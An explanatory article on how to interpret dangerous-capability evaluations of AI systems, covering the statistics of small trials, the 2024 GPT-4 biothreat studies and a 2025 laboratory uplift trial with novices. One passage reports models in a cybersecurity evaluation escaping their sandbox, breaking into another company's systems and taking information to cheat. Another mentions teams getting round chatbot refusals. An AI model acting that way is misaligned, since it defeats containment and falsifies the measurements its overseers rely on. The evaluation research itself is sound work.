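# Settling disputes over what dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems show

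## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the kinds of disagreement they produce

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Most of these evaluations cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, or AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Developers of frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) evaluate their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run these evaluations, as do independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

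Developers use the results in release decisions. Several have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that trigger stronger protections. These protections include safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. The Frontier Model Forum's industry guide, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes the common ways to use test results. A developer may compare a new model with an older one that it already judged safe. It may check whether the model removes a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or it may have people attempt a long part of a staged attack scenario, with and without the model, and compare how far they get.

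All of these comparisons leave room for argument, and competent people have read the same results in opposite ways. Their disagreement over how worried to be is usually made up of several narrower disputes that call for different evidence.

### The main kinds of test

The cheapest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that evaluators give to many models and score by the same rule. In biology the questions may cover virology or errors in a laboratory procedure. A model that fails is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that a model can. In January 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Lawrence Chan of METR thought companies were implicitly relying on low scores to justify releases. That argument was already getting harder to make. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology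 research questions, appeared in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them, and a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe then needs other evidence.

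Agent tasks are closer to real work than quizzes are, because the model has to plan, act and recover from its own mistakes. An evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal inside a simulated environment, perhaps a small network of dummy machines. A program then checks whether the model reached the goal. The method works only if the environment contains the model and the score reflects the skill being tested. Both conditions failed in July 2026. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is worthless as a measurement, although the break-in is itself strong evidence of hacking ability.

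In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists question a model and judge its answers. Lauren Kahn, one of the weapons-proliferation researchers OpenAI invited to test early versions of GPT-4, found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" and not very alarming, as reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information. According to Vaccaro, Song and colleagues in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), that gap is typical because most such exercises stop once the model produces harmful text, and few include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with a search engine.

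Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a baseline of ordinary resources, such as internet search. In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI system rather than to who used it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding a third group, the AI system working alone, to expose cases where the person merely relays the model's answer. These trials come closest to measuring how much an AI system would help someone cause harm, but a large one can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

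### Five places where people part

Suppose a developer reports that a model failed all ten of its attempts to break into a simulated company network. A critic could have several different reasons for not being reassured.

The critic may think the result is noise: ten more attempts might include a success.

Or the critic may think that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it depends on the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use. Vaccaro and colleagues list some of the conditions most likely to raise performance: practiced users, software that lets the model work in many steps, more computing time per answer, and further training on the subject. If a model fails without them, the test shows only that it did not succeed under poor conditions. The objection is much weaker when a model succeeds, because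 success with even crude prompts shows that the model can do the task.

Third, the testers may have had the wrong version of the model. A checkpoint, or saved version, may be weaker or stronger than the one the company releases. A model whose safeguards make it refuse to attack the network scores zero, just as an incapable model does, but its score may rise sharply once someone finds a way round the refusal. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to distinguish limits of capability from safety refusals.

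The test may also be a poor stand-in for the harm. A dummy network, for example, may have no defenders watching it. The gap is wider in biology, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen for use as a weapon, so testers must rely on safer tasks. CSIS gives second-hand figures from two studies that show how much the choice of task matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on completing the multi-step work by hand. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers use a stand-in only after showing that scores on it predict scores on other, similar tasks. They suggest that the prediction should account for at least a quarter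 of the variation in scores on tasks not used to develop it. This is a modest requirement, but few evaluations of this kind have tried to meet it.

Finally, two people can agree on everything so far and still disagree about what level of ability should trigger action. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and offer a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. But a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, and hardly anyone would treat them alike. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the older practice of other safety-critical industries by separating the analysis of how likely and how severe a harm is from the decision about how much risk to accept. Running the test again can't settle that decision, because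 it depends on how bad a missed danger or a false alarm would be.

Each kind of disagreement therefore has a different crux, meaning a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. If someone thinks a result is noise, having the model attempt the tasks more times can address that objection, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the testers withheld tools that a real attacker would have.

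### How much a few runs can establish

A model that fails ten times in ten attempts could still have a substantial success rate. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that still leaves this chance at 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, which is called a one-sided 95% upper bound. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail every attempt in about one of every 18 sets of ten. For larger n, the bound after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n, so it is about 10% after 30 failures and about 1% after 300. Even 1% may be too high where an attacker can easily try the same thing a thousand times.

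Sampling noise affects comparisons between models more than it affects individual scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the example of success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each, a 10-point gap that may be pure sampling noise. The standard error of that difference, the typical size of the error due to chance alone, is about 15 percentage points.

Any evaluation score is uncertain in three ways, and running the test again reduces only the first. The first is uncertainty over runs, because the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. The second is uncertainty over tasks, because a different and equally reasonable set of tasks would have given a different average. The third is uncertainty over systems, which is how far a finding about one model applies to other models or to the next version of the same one.

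For the first two, a formula shows why. With T tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(tasks)/T + σ²(runs)/(T × R),

where σ²(tasks) measures how much tasks differ in difficulty for the model and σ²(runs) how much results vary on a single task. Raising R shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. Take invented values for a test of 20 tasks that a model passes half the time: 0.16 for tasks and 0.09 for runs. With one run per task the standard error is 11.2 percentage points. Five runs per task bring it to 9.4, and a million runs would not bring it below 8.9. Four times as many tasks, with one run each, would halve it to 5.6.

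Measurements on real benchmarks look much the same. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates that repetition could narrow the intervals on one coding benchmark by at most 23%, and by at most 14% for the median model. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), three frontier models each made 20 attempts at each of 387 scenarios in simulated phone apps. The intervals for individual apps stayed wide after thousands of attempts, because the differences between apps outweighed all other sources of variation. Repetition does help when evaluators want to know whether one set-up beats another on a fixed set of tasks. Even then, small differences take many runs to detect, and halving the difference quadruples the number needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of a 500-task programming benchmark, on which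 an evaluator needs about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

Which interval a report should print depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ meaningfully. It also shows how to split the variation in scores into its sources. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, is a good example of the practice. It reports an interval that reflects the choice of tasks, a separate measure of run-to-run spread, and a paired test for comparing two models. The test first takes the difference between the models' scores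 on each task, so that hard tasks count against both equally.

None of these intervals covers the third uncertainty, because a result for one model is a sample of one system, no matter how many tasks and runs it is based on.

### Why a shared result can leave people apart

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change a person's belief in a claim. The most convenient form of the rule multiplies the person's prior odds on the claim by how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

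Suppose a test comes out positive 80% of the time if a model has some dangerous capability and 20% of the time if it does not. A positive result is four times as likely if the model has the capability, so it should multiply everyone's odds that it does by four. A sceptic who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, which is about 31%. A worried colleague who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, moves to 6 to 1, which is about 86%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to about 55.

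| What they learn | Sceptic's belief | Worried colleague's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 60% |
| One negative result | 3% | 27% |
| One positive result | 31% | 86% |
| Three independent positive results | 88% | 99% |
| Three overlapping positive results | 50% | 93% |

Three independent positive results multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise both people's estimates above 85%. But independence is hard to achieve. Three biology quizzes may draw on the same textbooks, and a model that passed the first by memorising them will probably pass the others the same way. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that, after one positive result, each later test comes out positive 90% of the time if the capability is present and 60% of the time if it is absent. Each later positive result then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the sceptic ends at 50%.

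The two people may also reject each other's percentages. If the sceptic thinks that a model without the capability would pass 70% of the time, because the quiz measures book knowledge, one positive result raises their estimate only from 10% to 11%. Disputes over elicitation, version and stand-in tasks are mostly disputes about these percentages. The calculation doesn't set the threshold for action, so two people who both arrive at 31% can still disagree about whether that is enough to delay a release.

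### The dispute over GPT-4 and biological threats

An early public dispute over a human trial illustrates most of these points. It concerned two studies from January 2024, both of which tested models that are now long out of date.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which twelve teams of three people played attackers and planned a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64, which is the chance of seeing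 a difference at least this large if the chatbots made none. The difference was not statistically significant by the conventional standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

Of three extra teams, two whose members had little experience of either biology or chatbots came last and third from last among the 15. The third, whose members knew how to get round a chatbot's refusals, came first, although the experts had not put its plan through the full review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, this team seemed to owe its score to careful reading of the scientific literature. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

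OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Participants worked alone. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could use both the internet and GPT-4. Graders marked the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which were written with AI help. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and summed up the finding as "at most a mild uplift".

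The dispute was over how OpenAI had reached its finding of "not significant". The company compared the groups separately on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, which made 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce two or three false alarms on average, and at least one 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a p-value must be below 0.001 to count as significant. In groups of 25 people, a real effect of moderate size will usually fail to meet that stricter threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction. It did not specify there whether that held for the experts, the students or both.

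Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, focused on the footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He was largely right about this. Matthew Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the same objection was the core of the public criticism, and added that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

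Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. When he counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, the group with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, every task would tend to favor it. He also noted that on one task 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. Even if those five experts were certain to succeed with or without GPT-4, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He made a sound proposal to use a larger group of experts and a single statistical test that the researchers register before they see any data. Registering the test in advance matters for his own case too, because total accuracy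 is easier to defend as the one proper test if it is chosen before anyone knows that it gives a significant result.

The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. OpenAI had itself written that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues turned that concern into rules, asking researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

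Many readers skipped the statistics. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, and its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. Another summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, described GPT-4 as no more risky than online search. Neither headline follows from the data. "Not significant" means that chance could plausibly have produced a difference of this size, but a real effect could also have produced it.

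RAND's figures illustrate the distinction. The difference of 0.22 points and the published test statistic imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, compared with an average of 3.52 for teams without one. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, with the chatbot somewhat hindering the planners, and with an improvement of more than a fifth. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they state beforehand the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the whole interval falls short of it. The dispute over noise thus became one over thresholds, because nobody had stated such a number for biological attack plans. OpenAI listed the lack of one among the limits of its own study.

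Better statistics would not have answered the other objections. One of RAND's two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google, so their scores reflect its safeguards as much as its knowledge. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. The experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the difference between the experts' gain of 0.88 and the students' gain of 0.25 mixes the effects of expertise and model version. Both studies also tested only written work, and Walsh thought both teams had overstated their conclusions by inferring the risk of an attack from plans or information.

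Much stronger models have since made the result outdated, however one interprets it. According to CSIS, by 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models beat expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests and outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. In 2024 OpenAI had asked whether an uplift was large enough to be conclusive, but it later wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

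## Virology test scores against a laboratory trial with novices

The two studies of January 2024 tested only written plans and answers, so they did not show how much an AI model helps someone working in a laboratory. Three later results bear on that question and at first seem to conflict. On the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, models outscored expert virologists. In a study by the American company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, novices with AI did far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. In the third, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

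The three results are compatible because they differ in who did the work and in how much had to go right for it to count as a success. The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, though it does rule out the very large gains a reader might expect from the test scores.

### What the virology test measures

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge a virologist needs when an experiment fails. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts each took part of the test and averaged 22%. The latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had already beaten 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the laboratory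 trial.

Strict scoring helps explain why experts averaged only 22%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer). Each question lists between four and ten statements, and test-takers earn credit only if they pick out every correct one. Someone who guesses on a question with four statements has about a 1 in 16 chance. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time. At 90% per statement, that rises to 48%. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a fairly modest gap in knowledge.

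The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report puts the full test at 279 questions, while Hindustan Times puts it at 322. Because 172 of the 279 questions require images, Beam's text-only score covers less than two-fifths of the test.

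The more important limit for judging the risk from novices is that an expert wrote the questions. Each question describes, in technical language, a problem that somebody has already noticed, but a novice in the lab may not know that anything has gone wrong.

### Novices with AI at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested people using the models. They recruited 57 novices in two groups. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI.

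People in the AI condition could compare answers from several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. Controls had the ordinary internet, with AI summaries in search results switched off. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Across eight benchmarks, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. On the virology test, assisted novices scored 27.7%, controls 5.1%, and experts working without AI 22.2%. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

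The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Assisted novices scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that the novices added much.

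Only one benchmark showed no gain from AI, a long virology design task on which assisted novices scored 53% and controls 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the task may have tested reading rather than searching. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

The models otherwise had their normal safeguards, and the paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the safeguards were easy to get past, because the researchers inferred the figure mostly from what participants wrote, and someone who never mentioned a refusal may not have asked for anything that would trigger one.

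The rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from only ten people, who may not resemble novices in general. Participants also knew when they were using AI, which may have affected their effort, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention preregistering the analysis in the paper's main text. The study is still good evidence that these models improved novices' answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' effect on physical laboratory work as an urgent open question.

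### Novices with AI at the bench

Earlier studies of that effect were small. In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory report a pilot with novices in a real laboratory. They distinguish the ability to plan a procedure from the ability to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues place this pilot among laboratory studies that were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

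Their own trial was much larger, with 153 participants. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, half were studying a biological science, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After everyone received four hours of training in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

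Both groups worked for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or human guidance, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Controls could watch videos and read discussion forums but couldn't post questions, and the study's devices and network blocked AI tools. Four controls later reported using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

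The AI group could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) turned off, so these filters can't explain the result. In the RAND exercise, by contrast, refusals had clearly hampered one of the chatbots.

The five tasks used harmless substitutes to represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, or main measure, was success at three of them: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The team registered this endpoint before the participants started, and registered the full analysis plan before learning which results belonged to which group. The scientists who judged the samples also did not know which group each sample came from.

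The team later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts, and lowered the pass mark for virus production to a level its own staff could reach. A critic might question these changes, but the team made both before seeing the results by group, so it could not have chosen them to favour one side.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
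| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is not a statistically significant difference. None of the differences on individual tasks was significant either.

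The secondary results weakly suggest that AI helped. The strongest evidence comes from cell culture (keeping cells alive), which the AI group completed about six days sooner on average. The p-value for the difference in success rates on this task was 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, with a p-value of 0.025. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and that last result would not be significant under the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied to its own study.

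They also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be because, as with Gary Marcus's five coins, the same people appear at every step. Someone who reaches the fourth step of a task must have passed the first three, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

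After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI raises the success rate. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less trust than a pre-registered result because the researchers chose the model after seeing how few people had finished.

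### Why three successes in a row are hard to interpret

The primary endpoint is sensible, because an attacker who had to build a virus would need every stage to work, but it is also very demanding. If the three tasks were independent and a novice had a 40% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Raising the chance on each task by one-fifth, to 48%, would raise the overall chance by almost three-quarters, to 11.1%.

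With about 76 people in each group, however, that would mean roughly five people finishing without AI and eight or nine with it. The researchers would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. If they could pool the three tasks as separate pieces of evidence, their chance would be slightly over one in two. The later analysis of all the tasks is useful because an all-or-nothing endpoint leaves out the successes of people who completed only one or two.

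Success on one laboratory task was not independent of success on the others. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate as the product of the rates for the separate tasks, but that product is too low. In the control group, 55% × 18% × 12% is about 1.2%, or one person in 76, whereas five people finished. The same calculation predicts one or two finishers in the AI group, and there were four. Evidently a few capable or persistent people tended to succeed at everything.

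The order of the work may also have mattered, because participants had to maintain cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. Completing the core tasks required producing a virus, which only nine controls and 14 people with AI did. Five of the nine controls also completed the DNA task, compared with four of the 14 with AI, so the main result of the eight-week trial depends on how 23 people did at one task. AI may have helped more people produce a virus while giving them little help with DNA. But if AI made no difference to how these 23 people did at the DNA task, a split at least this unfavourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in five.

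### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than they expected from their pilot work.

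By a rough calculation, the trial had about a 4 in 10 chance of detecting a true doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. That difference of 6.6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so it would typically be about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The trial's one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, required 1.645. The more common two-sided test requires 1.96, which would have lowered the chance to about 3 in 10. Hong and colleagues report a similar 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

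Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a completion rate of 27% for the AI group. A rise from 6.6% to 27% would be about 3.5 standard errors, and the trial would have detected it more than 9 times in 10.

So the trial is strong evidence against the success rate that forecasters had predicted, but weak evidence about a doubling. The whole interval for the primary endpoint lies below the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example, so by that standard the trial supports the claim that these models gave novices no worrying uplift. It supports that claim less well if a doubling would be worrying.

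### Why good answers did not become finished work

Hong et al. and later commentators have proposed several reasons for the gap between the computer-based and laboratory results. The novices may have lacked manual skill or used the models badly, the models may have given wrong advice, or eight weeks may have been too short.

The traditional explanation is a lack of manual skill, often called tacit knowledge because people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. The trial partly supports this, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for this reason, had the highest success rate of the core tasks, and AI seemed to help most there. If manual skill were the whole explanation, cell culture should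 have been among the hardest tasks and among those where AI helped least.

Participants' trouble with the DNA task had more to do with information. They had to work out which pieces and materials they needed, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommendations. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls but were no better at requesting the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

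This fits how participants' opinions changed between the second and eighth weeks. People with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. It reports that the models often gave incorrect advice and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Its opening example contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them with a 2026 model that gets both right.

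This clearly supports the explanation that the models gave wrong advice, and weakens the explanation that novices lacked only manual skill. It doesn't rule out that novices used the models poorly, because a model may answer wrongly when the question leaves out something important. If newer models give correct advice in the same situations, the trial's result on the DNA task may already be out of date. But finishing an experiment takes more than correct advice, and we can't tell from transcripts how many people would have succeeded with it.

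The evidence on poor use of the models is mixed. Some people in the AI group hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. That comparison can't settle much, because its interval for heavier use runs from lower odds of success to more than two and a half times the odds, and people may have used the models more when they were struggling. The researchers also made the comparison only for cell culture, a task for which participants had little trouble getting useful instructions.

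The Scale AI study offers firmer evidence that people got less from the models than they could have, because the models often beat the novices they were assisting. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to AI tended to do better. Deferring makes sense on a test where the model is usually more reliable than the person, but someone who deferred to a mid-2025 model when choosing DNA fragments could lose several days.

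Novices have trouble telling which situation they are in. When assisted participants in that study said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A novice may follow a bad suggestion and order the wrong materials, when an expert might have spotted the problem and asked a better question.

Lack of time probably mattered too. The AI group got further through the tasks, and some people who were partway through after eight weeks might have finished with more time. Participants could not start the RNA task until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. But more time would also have helped the controls, and on the DNA task, which opened early, the AI group finished no sooner than the controls did. Lack of time alone does not explain why the AI group led at every earlier step of the DNA task and then fell behind at the last one.

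The evidence points most strongly to wrong advice on the DNA task, made worse because novices couldn't recognise it as wrong. A trial could test this by giving a third group accurate written instructions. If those novices did much better than the group with AI, the main obstacle would be the quality of the models' advice. If they failed just as often, the main obstacle would be a lack of manual skill or time.

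Such a test is easier to agree on because the researchers on the different sides of this comparison are not opponents. SecureBio built the virology test, helped run the Scale AI study and helped analyze the transcripts. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio scientist, is the lead author of the paper on the virology test. He also sat on the independent committee that decided which participants in the laboratory trial had followed the study closely enough for the attendance-based analysis.

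### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the trial also object to its choice of participants, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. They argue that the most catastrophic attacks are likely to involve people who already have biological training, and that AI will help those people first. If they are right, a study of undergraduates with no laboratory experience tested the wrong group, and a reassuring result could distract from a real danger.

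Experts would probably gain in different ways than novices, because they can frame precise questions, judge the answers and supply the manual skill that a model lacks. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why their findings differ from reports of AI systems speeding up the work of trained researchers. Their trial does not set an upper limit on that kind of uplift.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that AI widens the pool of people who could attempt something harmful, and a small chance of success per person can matter when the pool is large. Deciding which group matters more requires numbers. For example, if 1 in 10,000 of a million novices and 1 in 20 of ten thousand experts could complete some dangerous project, there would be 100 capable novices and 500 capable experts. Tripling the rate among novices with AI would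 add 200 capable people, while raising the rate among experts by only half would add 250. The smaller uplift produces the larger increase in this case, but different starting figures could reverse the result. The comparison also depends on how many people in each group would want to cause harm, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The post published by METR largely accepts the objection. It describes the trial as a direct test of a single threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise could not do. It also calls for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift. It defends the novice trial as useful beyond that one threat, partly because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. That argument is reasonable as a guess about what models know but less convincing about what people can do with them, since the dispute is about the difference between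 a novice and an expert.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Skilled biologists are more difficult to recruit than students. It is also much less clear how to score an expert team's attempt at something new than a novice's attempt to produce a virus, which either succeeds or fails. Research with both peaceful and harmful uses needs closer supervision as well. Companies have attempted some expert trials, including Anthropic's with PhD-level biologists.

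### Repeating the trial as models change

Active Site says it intends to repeat and refine the study, and suggests extending it to people with more training. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared. One is clearly needed because new models are released so quickly. Four frontier models came out during the original trial, and the AI group got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's final weeks.

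By the approximation used above, a repeat of the same size would have about an 86% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points from the control group's 6.6%, the kind of uplift that METR gives as an example of a result that would matter. A trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's rate. The organisers could also make the tasks somewhat easier or extend the trial, so that more people finish and each participant supplies more information. If they registered a measure of progress through the steps in advance as a main result, they would rely less on analysis devised afterwards.

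People who could organise the trial were scarcer than money. Designing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions took four people more than a year of full-time work. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing an additional model would add relatively little.

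Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year. Each trial would test several models and check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. Developers would keep using benchmarks for releases between trials. They would also build safeguards before a trial showed the need for them, because the filters that block dangerous biological requests can take months to develop.

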